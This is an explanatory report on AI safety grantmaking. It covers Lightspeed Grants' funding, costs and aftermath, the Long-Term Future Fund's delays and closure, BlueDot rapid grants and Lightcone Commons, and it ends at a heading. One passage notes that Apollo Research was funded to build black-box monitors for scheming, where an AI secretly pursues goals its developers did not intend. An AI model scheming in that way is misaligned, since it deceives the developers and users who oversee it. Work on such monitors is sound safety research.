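A new grant programme does less good than its total suggests if its donors would have given the money to similar projects anyway. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety*, an autumn 2023 survey, counted five new grantmakers that year. Four of them had together committed $8.5 million to $9.7 million, including Lightspeed's original $5 million. The survey called it unclear how much of this was additional, partly because Tallinn had supported similar work before.

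For organisations that applied to both programmes, Lightspeed's money could replace the Survival and Flourishing Fund's, because the fund set its amounts after Lightspeed and aimed for a target combined total for each organisation. FAR AI got $472,577 from Lightspeed and $404,000 from the fund, or $876,577 in all. If the fund would have set the same target without Lightspeed, it would have recommended the full $876,577, and FAR AI gained nothing from applying to both. Lightspeed's grant would then have done some good only if the fund spent the $472,577 it saved on other applicants, rather than Tallinn keeping it.

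Thirteen recipients, with $2.77 million of Lightspeed's money, also had a grant or recommendation from the parallel programme. The remaining 82 lines, worth $6.85 million, had neither, but that money may not all be new, because that programme may have rejected some organisations on the grounds that Lightspeed had already given them enough. The table omits unsuccessful applications, so we can't tell these organisations from the ones that never applied.

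The totals for the parallel round suggest some displacement. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H2 Grant Round Application Announcement* (2023) estimated that the round would distribute $9 million to $21 million, without mentioning Lightspeed. Leaving out Lightspeed's grants, the round recommended $9.16 million, close to the bottom of the range. How much Lightspeed displaced depends on what the round would have recommended without it:

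| Recommendations without Lightspeed | Shortfall | As a share of Lightspeed's $9.62 million |
|---|---|---|
| $9 million | none | 0% |
| $15 million (midpoint) | $5.8 million | 61% |
| $21 million | $11.8 million | more than 100% |

The range is too wide to settle the question. Tallinn may have had Lightspeed in mind when he gave the fund its estimate, in which case he could have planned on the low end from the start. The evaluators may also have found fewer good projects than expected.

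*Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* puts the fund's giving in the first half of the year at about $21 million. In the second half, the parallel round and Lightspeed together recommended $18.78 million, which is much closer to that figure than the parallel round's $9.16 million alone. This is what we would expect if Tallinn had a rough sum in mind for each half-year and Lightspeed used up part of it. But the comparison covers only two half-years, and another donor, the Future of Life Institute, contributed about $1.5 million to the parallel round.

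Tallinn's yearly giving is weak evidence the other way. He had pledged to give at least 20,000 times the lowest price of the cryptocurrency ether each year, which came to $23.8 million in 2023. He reported that his donations funded $44 million of grants that year, so he didn't have to cut other grants to keep Lightspeed within the pledged amount. His total can clearly grow, but it also grew to $51 million the following year, when there was no Lightspeed round, according to *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn, 2025).

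The second tranche is better evidence of new money. Tallinn planned to give about $5 million but gave almost twice that after the evaluators rated the applications. Seeing so many projects that his evaluators liked may have persuaded him to give more, as Habryka hoped donors would. But since the parallel round set its amounts later, he could have made up the difference there.

The $3.91 million on lines with a person's name is the money most likely to have made a difference to its recipients. The Survival and Flourishing Fund did not support individuals without a host organisation, so few of these applicants could have gone there instead. The Long-Term Future Fund did support individuals and might have paid for some of them, but it was short of money that summer. Even if Tallinn's total giving had stayed the same, Lightspeed would have moved part of it from established organisations to people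 who had trouble reaching him through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Whether that was an improvement depends on the projects, which are hard for outsiders to judge because the list gives a purpose for so few of them.

### What some recipients did next

Lightspeed was rarely an organisation's only supporter, so it deserves only part of the credit for later work. Its share varied widely even within the two programmes. It provided 71% of the $565,627 recommended for Palisade Research, but 6% of the $455,400 for Timaeus, another technical research group.

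Lightspeed recommended $197,659 for the Long-Term Future Fund, itself a grantmaker, and the parallel round recommended $564,000 for it. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, who run the fund or work for it, reported paying out $5.36 million in 141 grants between May 2023 and March 2024. If the fund paid out all of Lightspeed's money in those 11 months, that money covered just under 4% of the total, or about five average grants. Adding Lightspeed's grants to the fund's when totaling AI safety funding for the year would count that money twice.

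Apollo Research was due $882,500 from the two programmes, 31% of it from Lightspeed. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI companies, later listed Apollo in its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* as one of 11 recipients that together received more than $5 million. Apollo's project is to build monitors for scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. The monitors are "black box", meaning that they look only at what the system does and don't need access to its inner workings. The award suggests that other funders also thought well of Apollo, though it came before it was known whether the monitors worked.

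MATS London, the British arm of SERI MATS, received $282,300 from Lightspeed. The wider programme was still training researchers more than a year later. Open Philanthropy recommended $660,000 for research projects by the programme's winter 2024–25 cohort, whose members received mentoring, talks and workshops on AI safety and governance. These two sums, the $885,000 speculation grant, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommendations for 2024 and 2025 total about $2.76 million. Lightspeed provided 10% of that, and its share would be smaller if there were other donors.

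## What the round cost, and why no second one followed

JJ Hepburn, who wanted to see Lightspeed run again, later asked Habryka why it hadn't and what the first round had cost. Habryka replied that the five evaluators had each received $20,000 and the round had taken roughly eight months of Lightcone staff time, much of it his own. He didn't think Lightcone could keep running rounds without about $500,000 a year for the work.

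### What it cost to give away $10 million

The cost of eight months of staff time depends on how one values Habryka's share. He valued his time at about $700,000 a year, his estimate of what an extra year of his work was worth to Lightcone. He took no salary at that point because he was donating more to Lightcone than it would have paid him, so a salary would only have added to his taxes. The core staff cost about $230,000 a year each, including insurance, payroll taxes and office space, based on the budget Habryka discussed in the comments on Lightcone's 2024 fundraising post, *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*.

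| Value of staff time | Eight months of staff | With the evaluators' $100,000 | Share of $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $230,000 a year for everyone | $153,000 | $253,000 | 2.5% |
| Half at $230,000, half at Habryka's $700,000 | $310,000 | $410,000 | 4.1% |
| $700,000 a year for everyone | $467,000 | $567,000 | 5.7% |

Habryka's $500,000 a year is near the top of this range. He may have been allowing for distraction, since he said the round also took up a lot of the organisation's attention. Eight months of staff time is about a tenth of a year's work for a core team of seven, the size of Lightcone's at the end of 2024.

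If Lightcone gave away $10 million a year, an overhead of $500,000 would be 5% of it. Lightcone's fundraising page on Manifund, *Lightcone Infrastructure*, puts the amount distributed at about $8 million, which would make the overhead 6%. Both figures are higher than the overhead of under 3% at Fast Grants, mostly because Lightspeed's grants were smaller. Fast Grants spent at most $1.5 million on overhead for about 260 grants, or at most $5,800 per grant. At $500,000 for 95 grants, Lightspeed spent $5,300 per grant. Its average grant was about half as large, so a similar overhead per grant was a larger share of the money.

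Fast Grants cost $250 or less per application, against about $830 for Lightspeed. Its volunteer reviewers worked at most 800 hours, so paying them $100 an hour would have added no more than $80,000, or 0.16% of the $50 million. The founders' time probably matters more, because the Mercatus Center's 3% charge presumably leaves out the hours Collison, Cowen and Hsu spent designing the programme and finding donors. Those hours could have added a good deal if they were valued as highly as Habryka values his.

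Like Fast Grants, Lightspeed relied on an existing system. It used software that Lightcone had spent years building with the Survival and Flourishing Fund. A first round would probably cost a newcomer without such a system more than $500,000.

### Nobody to pay for the work

Habryka called it ironic that money was one of the main obstacles to a second round. Open Philanthropy had told Lightcone it would support only Lightcone's work on LessWrong, and that support soon ended too.

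The record of the 2023 grants largely supports his account. Open Philanthropy recommended $2.96 million over two years. Of this, $370,000 was an "exit grant" for Lightcone's other work, a last payment to soften the end of Open Philanthropy's support. But the remaining $2.59 million was for LessWrong "and exploratory work on new projects", and some of that could perhaps have gone towards a grant round, depending on what the two sides meant by "exploratory". Lightcone would still have had to find the $500,000 a year from a grant that averaged about $1.3 million a year and was mainly for running LessWrong.

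The LessWrong money then stopped because Good Ventures, the Moskovitz and Tuna foundation that pays for much of what Open Philanthropy recommends, would no longer fund Lightcone. Habryka attributed this to worries about Moskovitz's reputation. Eli Rose, who had worked on several of the Lightcone grants at Open Philanthropy, confirmed that Good Ventures had stopped funding the area before his team decided whether to continue. Rose rated LessWrong highly but had no strong view on Lightcone's other current projects, and he was sceptical of some items on its wish list for new money, which included infrastructure for donors. Open Philanthropy might therefore have declined to pay for a second Lightspeed round even if Good Ventures had been willing.

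Habryka's grantmaking also made it harder for Lightcone to raise money elsewhere. For five years he had spent 10% to 20% of his time as a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund. Because of that conflict of interest, Lightcone had never applied there or, up to the end of 2024, to the EA Infrastructure Fund. At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, about half the evaluators typically had to stay out of decisions on Lightcone because they were friends with people who worked there. This is a serious handicap under the S-Process, where a project needs only one keen evaluator, because the exclusions may remove that person.

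Lightcone could have covered the cost by charging for its work. Fiscal sponsors usually take 6% to 12% of the money they handle (Habryka, 2025, *Toss a bitcoin to your Lightcone*), so a 5% fee would not have been unusual. Habryka had not felt comfortable applying to a programme like Lightspeed for Lightcone's own costs, because people who build a system for handing out money and then draw on it invite suspicion of corruption. This is a good reason not to let evaluators chosen by Lightcone award it a grant, but a weaker reason to refuse a flat fee that the donors agree to before applications open, since Lightcone couldn't increase the fee by influencing the results. When Hepburn asked how the first round's operations had been funded, Habryka described only the costs and didn't say whether he had ever proposed a fee to Tallinn.

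Tallinn would have had to think the fee was worth paying. If it took $500,000 out of $10 million, the remaining $9.5 million would need to do about 5.3% more good per dollar to match the full $10 million given another way. Habryka's best guess is that the S-Process doubled the value of more than $100 million in donations, and he is more confident that it added at least 20% to 30%. He published no calculation for either figure.

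Even if he is right, the estimate does little to justify Lightspeed, because Tallinn could already use the S-Process through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Lightspeed would have had to beat that fund by 5.3%. It may have done so by reaching individuals who couldn't apply there, but nobody seems to have measured this.

### The FTX claim

Habryka's other reason was that giving away millions of dollars did not combine well with being sued by FTX. When a company goes bankrupt, its estate can try to recover money the company gave away beforehand and share it among the creditors. A charity may have to repay the money even if it suspected nothing and has already spent it.

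Lightcone received about $4 million in grants from FTX in 2022. FTX also put up a $1 million deposit with an escrow company when Lightcone was buying a hotel in Berkeley, now its conference venue, Lighthaven. The sale closed on 4 November 2022, a week before FTX filed for bankruptcy, and the deposit was never returned to FTX. Habryka said Lightcone had never owned that money, but the FTX estate included it in its claim of about $5 million.

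By the time the FTX fraud became clear, Lightcone had spent or committed nearly all the grant money. It ran out of cash in early 2023 and was in debt until around the third quarter, so it launched Lightspeed while it could not pay its bills. Habryka asked Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund for money to return to FTX's creditors. Open Philanthropy refused, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave barely enough to cover Lightcone's existing debts.

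The estate had already tried to contact Lightcone in 2023. Habryka spent months choosing a bankruptcy lawyer, and nearly every one he interviewed told him not to reply yet. He later thought this advice was a mistake. Lightcone eventually offered about $700,000, which he described as a large fraction of what it had. The estate rejected the offer without countering and sued.

PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024) lists the case as filed in the Delaware bankruptcy court on 13 May 2024, with claims for fraudulent transfer and recovery of money. The Center for Applied Rationality, a non-profit that teaches reasoning skills, is the first defendant listed because it was Lightcone's fiscal sponsor. The estate also sued Lightcone Infrastructure, Inc., a separate company that Habryka had set up for future projects. He said it had done nothing except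 receive $50 from him. In June the two sides agreed to give the defendants more time to respond.

They had settled by the end of 2024. According to *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, Lightcone paid $1.7 million, plus legal fees of about $600,000, or 15% of the $4 million FTX had granted it. Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's parent organisation put up the $1.7 million but treated $1.29 million of it as an advance. To recover that, Tallinn now pays Lightcone only half of what his evaluators recommend, until the withheld half adds up to $1.29 million. The advance and the legal fees will together cost Lightcone about $1.9 million, enough to run Lightspeed for almost four years at Habryka's estimate.

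Habryka also wrote that the defence had taken most of his energy for a year. He said he had postponed another project, a research institute on humanity's future, partly because the lawsuit had made Lightcone a bad place for new ventures. The lawsuit could therefore explain why there was no round in 2024, but not why there was none in 2025, when the case was over. The shortage of operating money lasted longer and probably mattered more.

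By Habryka's rough count, Lightcone was left with a sixth of its 2022 funding. It had lost FTX and Open Philanthropy, which had each provided about a third, and Tallinn was withholding half of the remaining third. Annual spending fell from $8 million to $3 million, and for six to eight months in 2024 staff worked for about half their normal pay on average. An organisation in that position would find it hard to justify spending $500,000 a year on raising money for other people's projects.

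Individuals without a host organisation lost the most when Lightspeed did not run a second round. The donors needed it less, because Tallinn could still give through the Survival and Flourishing Fund's rounds and make fast grants through its Speculators.

### The retrospective that did not appear

After the Survival and Flourishing Fund published the list of grants, Habryka wrote in a forum comment that Lightcone might release a retrospective on Lightspeed soon. Lightcone does not appear to have done so. The 2024 fundraising post mentions the round only briefly and wrongly dates it to "earlier this year", and the 2025 post quotes the same passage. Habryka's Manifund profile links to a "2025 retrospective", but that is the 2025 fundraising post, which covers Lightcone as a whole.

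Fast Grants and the Future Fund both published accounts of their programmes. For Lightspeed, the most useful information to publish would be the dates on which each of the 600 applicants applied, got an answer and, if successful, got the money. These would show whether everyone who asked for a 14-day answer received one, and how many venture grants Lightspeed made. Lightcone should already have most of these dates.

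A retrospective would also need to give the missing purposes of the 68 grants and the amount that came from donors other than Tallinn. It should separate the cost of choosing grants from the cost of paying them out, which Hepburn asked about, because a new funder could hire someone else to handle payments.

The hardest question is whether the grants did any good. Lightcone is unusually well placed to compare applicants just above and just below the cut-off, a comparison Fast Grants did not publish, because its software can show which projects another million dollars would have paid for. Both groups would be small and the projects very different from one another, so only a large difference in outcomes would be informative.

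### Plans for a revival

Lightcone has not announced another round as of October 2026. Habryka told Hepburn that he was interested in restarting Lightspeed but didn't know whether the work could be sustained. He did not answer Hepburn's question about whether there would be enough money for grants if somebody covered the operations. At the end of 2024, Habryka was more ambitious, writing that Lightspeed could grow into a way to distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

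A year later he wrote that Lightcone had done less on funding infrastructure in 2025, largely because it lacked money. His plans for 2026 did not mention a second Lightspeed round. They centred on expanding the ARM Fund, which had become a Lightcone programme that year. He hoped to build tools that let many donors coordinate, agree on fair shares of a project's cost and see a steady supply of promising applications. Lightspeed had similar aims, but these tools wouldn't require a single deadline for everyone.

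Habryka expected much of the new money to come from employees of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. In December 2025 he put the chance that Anthropic would go public in 2026 at about 35%. If it did, he thought its staff might be trying to give away more than $5 billion a year by the end of 2026, though perhaps only half would go out. Even half would mean about 25,000 grants a year at Lightspeed's average grant size. Five evaluators could not handle that many, so a successor would need many more evaluators or much larger grants. He also admitted that Lightcone's rather adversarial stance towards AI companies made it a poor choice to distribute all of this money.

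Lightcone's own finances may limit how much of this it can attempt. Habryka wrote that it would probably shut down if it raised less than $1.4 million for 2026, and that $2 million would let it carry on as before and take on at least one more major project. Its donation page, *Our 2026 Fundraiser*, shows $1,457,155 raised towards the $2 million, though that total may not include gifts made in other ways.

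## Year-round applications: the Long-Term Future Fund and today's small rapid grants

Without a second Lightspeed round, the obvious place for an individual to ask for money was the Long-Term Future Fund, which took applications all year. It started in 2017 and had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million by August 2026, according to EA Funds. The median applicant between January 2022 and April 2023 heard back in 29 days. Yet Asya Bergal, who chaired the fund then, thought it had not stayed fast and reliable as it grew and could not be counted on to answer urgent applications in time.

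### More applications than the managers could handle

The fund made 34 grants in 2020 and 263 in the year to March 2023, according to Bergal's *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*. Applications averaged 35 a month in the second half of 2021, 69 in 2022 and 90 in early 2023. The fund's managers still worked on it for a few hours a week, alongside other jobs.

A part-time team can suddenly become overwhelmed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten managers each give the fund 28 hours a month and that each application takes four hours in total. They can handle 70 applications a month. At 35 a month they have time to spare, and at 69 they just keep up. At 90 the backlog grows by 20 a month, so after half a year 120 applications are waiting. The team can stop the backlog growing only by adding people, spending less time on each application or rejecting more of them after a quick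 look.

In *May 2023 to March 2024*, Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024) reported 825 applications to the Long-Term Future Fund over those 11 months. The fund turned down 153 of them without a full evaluation, as "desk rejections".

The median wait is little guide to how long the slowest decisions took. Bergal gave a median of 29 days and a mean of 54 for the fund. Both figures would be correct if 80 of 100 applicants heard back after 29 days and the other 20 after 154 days, or about five months, though the real distribution was surely messier.

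Quick rejections can also lower the median decision time. If the median was 29 days for all 825 of the later applicants, and the 153 desk rejections were the fastest answers, then 412 of the other 672 applicants (61%) waited longer than 29 days. Unanswered applications have no decision time, so they can't raise the median until someone decides them.

One forum user suggested that the fund improve its statistics by counting only applications at least three months old, reporting the share still unanswered, and giving the times by which 20%, 50%, 80% and 95% of applicants had heard back. The fund would also say whether it had counted hopeless applications. In the example above, the 80% figure would be 29 days and the 95% figure 154 days, which would warn applicants that they might wait a long time.

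### Waiting for the fund to find money

Some applicants waited because the fund was short of cash. On 3 July 2023 it had $992,871 in reserve, and it had been spending about $1 million a month that spring. The managers had already evaluated the grants they put on hold and liked them, but the applicants had not received a decision.

A forum user reported talking to an applicant who had never heard of the measure and suspected that their application was on hold. Another person, who had applied at the end of April, had heard nothing four months later despite emailing twice. A manager apologised and said the fund had missed the emails. The fund could have sent a standard email telling people that their application had cleared the bar but that there was no money yet, so that they could look elsewhere.

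The fund raised its bar for grants a few more times in 2023 as its money ran low, and the bar peaked around September. Donations later allowed the fund to lower the bar to about its early 2023 level. Open Philanthropy helped by adding two dollars for every dollar from small donors until it reached its $3.5 million limit.

The acceptance rate fell from 37.4% in the period to April 2023 to 19.3% in the next 11 months, when the fund accepted 159 of 825 applications. The most likely cause is the higher bar, though the quality of the applications may have changed too. A surge in applications doesn't explain the drop, because the fund received 75 a month, fewer than in early 2023.

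### The fund closes

Linchuan Zhang, the 2024 report's main author, joined EA Funds full-time to work mostly on the Long-Term Future Fund. This should have eased the shortage of staff time, but it is hard to tell how much. Neither the report nor the announcement two years later that the fund was closing gave response times.

That announcement came on 11 August 2026, the same day the fund's successor launched, according to the EA Forum's *Transformative AI Fund* (2026). In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the outgoing lead, Caleb Parikh, explained that he and the other managers had more valuable things to do. The fund had deliberately relied on people who spent most of their time running organisations or doing research, because he trusted their judgement about such work. But he accepted that many small grants are processed much better by people who do little else.

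Parikh also found that the grants he was most excited about often created the most legal work and risk for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which housed the fund. These grants went to individuals, companies, or projects close to policy and advocacy. He noticed that he was choosing which grants to consider partly by how easily the Centre could process them. More evaluators would not have solved this problem. It also matters for speed, because individuals are the applicants least able to wait.

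The successor, the Transformative AI Fund, started with about $1 million and a full-time team under Lowe Lundin, who previously ran AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation. It is always open to applications. Its grants typically range from $10,000 to $150,000 and rarely exceed $300,000, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*.

Lundin's team wants to answer quickly but has declined to name a target until it is confident of meeting it. It expected to be slower in its first months and planned to publish its actual response times in quarterly reports, the first due before the end of 2026. Its caution is understandable after the trouble the Future Fund had with its 14-day target, but applicants have no date to plan around and no way to tell whether an answer is late. A cautious range, revised every few months, would be more useful to them than no estimate.

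### The argument over deadlines

JJ Hepburn thought the Long-Term Future Fund would have served applicants better by holding funding rounds. He had applied more often to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, mostly, he said, because it had deadlines. When people can apply at any time, many put it off and some never apply.

He also thought rounds made rejection easier to understand. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had supported him in one round and rejected him in a later one, and he could look at the new winners and accept that their projects were better. With rolling applications, a rejected applicant may notice that a similar or weaker project got money a year earlier, without knowing that the bar was lower then. Rounds also make it clear when it makes sense to reapply.

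The Long-Term Future Fund's history supports him on this. A project that narrowly missed the fund's bar in September 2023 could have cleared it the following spring unchanged. Zhang and colleagues told donors that the hypothetical projects they had described as narrow rejections should now be narrow acceptances. An applicant would have had to follow the fund's posts closely to know that it was worth applying again.

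A third advantage of rounds is that everyone knows the dates. This matters less, because a fund with rolling applications could promise each applicant an answer within 60 days. That promise is harder to keep, though, because, as Bergal pointed out, every application has its own due date.

One of the fund's managers replied to Hepburn that a fair share of its most valuable grants needed a very quick answer. Applications also vary widely in how long they take to evaluate. In a round, the quick ones have to wait for the rest, and the fund has to reject some promising ones because it runs out of time to investigate them.

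The fund's grants from 2023 and early 2024 show how wide that variation was. Joshua Clymer asked for $1,500 to rent computing power for his first technical project, which tested whether language models that learn to follow instructions on easy tasks also follow them on hard ones. He later published the results. A grant this small, for a problem this clear, needs little discussion, and holding it for a funding round would only delay the work.

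A $99,330 grant to Alignment Ecosystem Development, which maintains about 15 websites and other projects for people interested in AI safety, was much harder to decide on. The manager handling the application strongly supported it, but two others who studied it closely were not convinced. They worried that the group was doing too many things at once, and that weak material might put newcomers off the field. The managers voted, and the grant passed. The fund generally leaned towards approving a grant when one manager was very excited and the others were neutral, so average opinion mattered less in practice than one might expect from its scoring system.

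Another applicant wanted a year's salary to study security risks from new biotechnology. Zhang did not know the subject well enough to judge it alone, so he asked an academic for frank comments and then checked the reasoning with a second researcher. Meanwhile, the applicant found other funding to cover most of the year, and the fund paid the remaining $17,000. The delay worked out well because another funder took on most of the cost, but it would have been a bad outcome if the applicant had given up.

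How long applicants wait depends on how often the funder holds a round. With a deadline every *N* months and answers *D* months after each deadline, an applicant waits between *D* and *N* + *D* months. If deadlines are three months apart and decisions take one month, the wait is one to four months, and averages two and a half if applications arrive evenly. If Hepburn is right that people apply just before deadlines, most will wait little more than a month, but someone who loses their funding the day after a deadline will still wait about four months.

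Frequent rounds also weaken the objection about hard cases, since a funder can carry an unresolved application into the next round rather than reject it. They help urgent applicants much less, and a researcher who has to accept or turn down a job within two weeks needs another way to get an answer.

### Separate services for separate needs

Hepburn proposed that different funders do different jobs. He wrote that if he set up a fund, it would have rounds, and he would accept that it couldn't help people who needed a very fast answer or whose projects needed a long investigation. He thought the Long-Term Future Fund had, for historical reasons, ended up trying to serve everyone, was struggling to do so, and was crowding out new funders. A single application form for every kind of request can't include dates specific enough to be very useful.

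The earlier example illustrates his point. A fund that answers 80 people in 29 days and 20 people in 154 days can safely promise everyone an answer only within 154 days. If two funds split the work, one can promise 29 days and the other 154, so the 80 people in the faster queue can make plans.

Separate funds work only if applicants can tell which one to apply to. Someone asking for $1,500 in computing power can, but the biotechnology researcher probably couldn't have known that Zhang would need two outside opinions, and Alignment Ecosystem Development could hardly have predicted that the managers would disagree. A single fund could get much of the same benefit by reading every application within a week and then telling each applicant which of two dates applied to them. Each separate fund also needs donors, staff and a way of paying people, and these demands stopped Lightspeed.

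### BlueDot Impact's rapid grants

BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that runs courses on AI safety, now offers something close to Hepburn's separate services, but within one organization. It offers four kinds of grant for work on AI safety and biosecurity, all open to applications year-round. The figures below are from BlueDot Impact's *Rapid Grants* and *Grants*, except the averages, which are calculated from those figures.

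| Grant | Size | Stated decision time | Grants made | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid | up to $20,000 | 5 days on average | 1,362 | $4.3 million | $3,200 |
| Career transition | $20,000–$200,000 | none | 84 | $5.3 million | $63,000 |
| Media | $20,000–$200,000 | about 4 weeks | 11 | $803,000 | $73,000 |
| Seed (new projects and organisations) | $20,000–$200,000 | about 4 weeks | 19 | $1.5 million | $79,000 |

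The four programmes together have awarded about $11.9 million, roughly a fifth more than Lightspeed's approximately $10 million. BlueDot makes the decisions itself. Applying for a rapid grant takes about 15 minutes, and recipients send a short report within 60 days of finishing.

BlueDot's rapid grants began much smaller. In 2024, only people currently taking or teaching a BlueDot course could apply, and BlueDot tried to answer within two working days, according to BlueDot Impact's *Rapid grants for BlueDot projects*. It reimbursed project costs, such as hosting a website or recruiting people for an experiment. It did not normally pay applicants for their time, or for equipment they could be expected to own already.

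BlueDot Impact's *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants* reports 77 grants averaging around $650, mostly for computing power. Staff thought some of the best grants were for other things, and they had sometimes approached people to encourage them to apply. BlueDot therefore widened the scheme to include events and community work, and raised the maximum to $10,000. Its target turnaround became five working days, with a possible phone call for anything above $5,000. The maximum has since doubled to $20,000, and the grants can now cover living costs.

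Most of the growth seems to have come in 2026. Opportunities for Youth (2026), a site that lists funding, still gave BlueDot's total as "88+" grants on 22 April. If that figure was current, BlueDot made about 1,270 more by late November, or about 40 a week. It has made more grants than the Long-Term Future Fund did in nine years, with about an eighth of the money.

BlueDot calculated its five-day average itself and has published no percentiles or separate figures for larger requests. The average is still more informative than a target because it describes what happened. BlueDot doesn't publish the total number of applications, so outsiders can't work out the chance of success. It also gives no general payment time. Successful applicants submit a claim, and BlueDot carries out any checks it needs, then pays the full amount at once on the timetable in the acceptance email. It can't send money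 to 23 countries and territories, including China, India and Russia.

BlueDot can decide quickly partly because its rapid grants are small, so a long review would cost a lot relative to the grant. Four hours of an evaluator's time at $100 an hour would cost $400, which is 13% of the average rapid grant but only 1% of the Long-Term Future Fund's average grant in 2023–24, about $38,000. BlueDot also knows many of its applicants from its courses. It no longer requires applicants to have taken one, but says that members of its community or the wider field are more likely to win grants. Fast Grants saved time in a similar way by accepting only scientists whom a university had already hired.

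These grants can't replace the Long-Term Future Fund's support for full-time researchers. The fund paid one of them, Logan Smith, $40,000 every six months for two years. At that rate, the average rapid grant would cover about two weeks, and the largest possible one would cover three months. Someone leaving a job to work on AI safety would need a career transition grant instead, and BlueDot's grants page gives no decision time for those.

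### Rounds that never close

The tools for donors that Habryka had planned for 2026 became Lightcone Commons, which opened that summer. It does much of the same work as Lightspeed Grants under a different name, using a version of the same software. In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka (2026) expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million. The donors included Tallinn, Moskovitz, the ARM Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund, which decided to spend up to three-quarters of its remaining money mainly through Lightcone Commons.

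Lightcone now charges a fee, as it could have done in 2023. It takes 3% of the grant money for itself and 2% for the evaluators, with lower rates for very large donors. At the full rate, a $15 million round would bring Lightcone $450,000, nearly the $500,000 a year Habryka thought Lightspeed needed. With four rounds a year, a lack of operating money should no longer be the obstacle it was.

People can apply to the programme at any time, and each application goes into the next round, with one planned every three months. Answers come two months after the deadline. Someone who applied on the first deadline, 22 August 2026, could expect an answer around 22 October, after 61 days, while someone who applied a day later would wait until about 22 January, or 152 days. Lightspeed had allowed only one month after its deadline, so the main round has become slower, perhaps because Habryka had seen how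 long donors can take.

Donors could cause delays again, because Habryka wants every donor to approve their final list of grants before a round ends, and whenever one changes their budget, the others may change theirs. If this goes on too long, he can broker a compromise or remove a donor. Once the lists are final, donors have two months to pay, and anyone who doesn't is barred from future rounds. By mid-November, Lightcone Commons had announced that the first round's grants were decided, so those decisions were at most about three weeks late.

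For applicants who need money quickly, donors can give individuals a budget to make immediate grants, much as Speculators do. If one of these individuals gives a project $10,000 and the next round also funds it, the first $10,000 of that award goes back into the individual's budget. Habryka expected few such grants in the first round. He hopes that in later rounds most successful applicants will get at least part of their money within one to two weeks of applying, but this is still untested. A screening team reads every application as it arrives, so it could probably tell the weakest applicants within days that they have little chance, but Habryka has not promised this.

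Lightcone Commons also makes it easier for applicants to use several funders. It has imported recent applications from Manifund, the Long-Term Future Fund and grantmaking.ai, a public project database that launched its own $1 million round of $5,000 to $50,000 grants, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 441*. But people with open applications at the Long-Term Future Fund had applied to a fund that decided cases one at a time. They now had to wait for a round whose results were due 72 days after the fund announced its closure, unless somebody made them a direct grant.

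## Does deciding faster mean choosing worse?

A longer wait could be worth it if it helped funders choose better projects. Research on grant review offers some evidence on this, but much of it concerns the NIH, the American medical research funder, and none of the studies below compared fast decisions with slow ones.

### The case for speed

Delay can end a project that a funder would have paid for, because the applicant takes another job or a collaborator leaves. It can also shrink a project that goes ahead, if the applicant is free only until a certain date.

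It is hard to say how often this happens. The Fast Grants survey is little help because it compared a fast grant with no grant, rather than with a slower one.

The other argument for deciding quickly is that extra review changes few decisions. Linchuan Zhang came to this view early on, when he worked part-time at the Long-Term Future Fund. He reasoned that good applications will get funded and bad ones won't, however long anyone studies them, so more review can only matter for applications near the funding bar. Some of these could do either a lot of good or a lot of harm, and deserve a longer review if it can settle which. But Zhang thought most were projects of modest value, so wrongly funding or rejecting one would matter little. He would rather spend the time persuading a capable person to start something new.

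### The case for care

Zhang also thought that the best grants were far better than the marginal ones, even when judged before anyone knew the results. One grantmaker he quoted guessed that the top tenth of grants did at least ten times as much good per dollar as the bottom tenth. If so, a funder that overlooks one of the best projects in a hurried review loses at least as much good as it would by wrongly rejecting ten of the weakest projects it funds.

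Zhang's two views are consistent only if the best projects are easy to recognise. Habryka guessed that more time would have turned up more worthwhile Lightspeed grants, which suggests that many good projects are not obvious on a first reading, though he didn't say how many of them would have been outstanding.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, found that he was poor at judging grant applications outside his own field. *So You Want To Run A Microgrants Program* describes how he received 656 applications, on subjects from antibiotics to African swine fever, for a programme that gave away $1.5 million. People told him to answer within a month or two. He recruited five people who knew biology, and their ratings correlated with one another at 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. His own guesses correlated with theirs at only 0.15.

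Even the biologists missed things. They judged the science behind one project to be sound, but a friend of Alexander's who invested in start-ups asked why it needed money when an incubator known for its generosity had already backed it. The friend also noticed that an impressive executive had disappeared from the project's recent reports, and suspected that the incubator had lost confidence. He raised these doubts in one online chat, so the programme needed someone with the right experience more than it needed extra months.

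An evaluator without such help tends to rely on reputation. Alexander admits that an endorsement from Patrick Collison moved an application to the top of his pile. He was also impressed when a project listed George Church, a famous Harvard geneticist, as an adviser, until he saw several more that did the same. One of Alexander's biologists, who worked for Church, explained that Church found it hard to say no.

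Funders may also approve a project because other funders did. If two funders approve a project only because a first one did, it has three approvals but only one real assessment. Alexander worried that richer donors would back projects because he had funded them. The risk seems high in AI safety, which has few funders, most of whom know one another.

Relying on acquaintances is harder to condemn. Zhang pointed out that the people closest to an applicant often know the most about the work, so excluding them leaves the decision to people who know less and need longer to catch up. But relying on acquaintances puts applicants the evaluators don't know at a disadvantage.

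The most serious worry is that a fast programme will fund something harmful. Three proposals received the highest possible rating from one of Alexander's evaluators and the lowest from another. Some of the disagreements were about science, but others were more fundamental. One person might like an idea for what it would let people do with viruses, while another pointed out that this included bioterrorism. A second reader can raise this kind of objection within a day, so a fast programme could make time for a quick check for harm even if it skipped every other kind of review.

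### Scientists' criticism of quick grants

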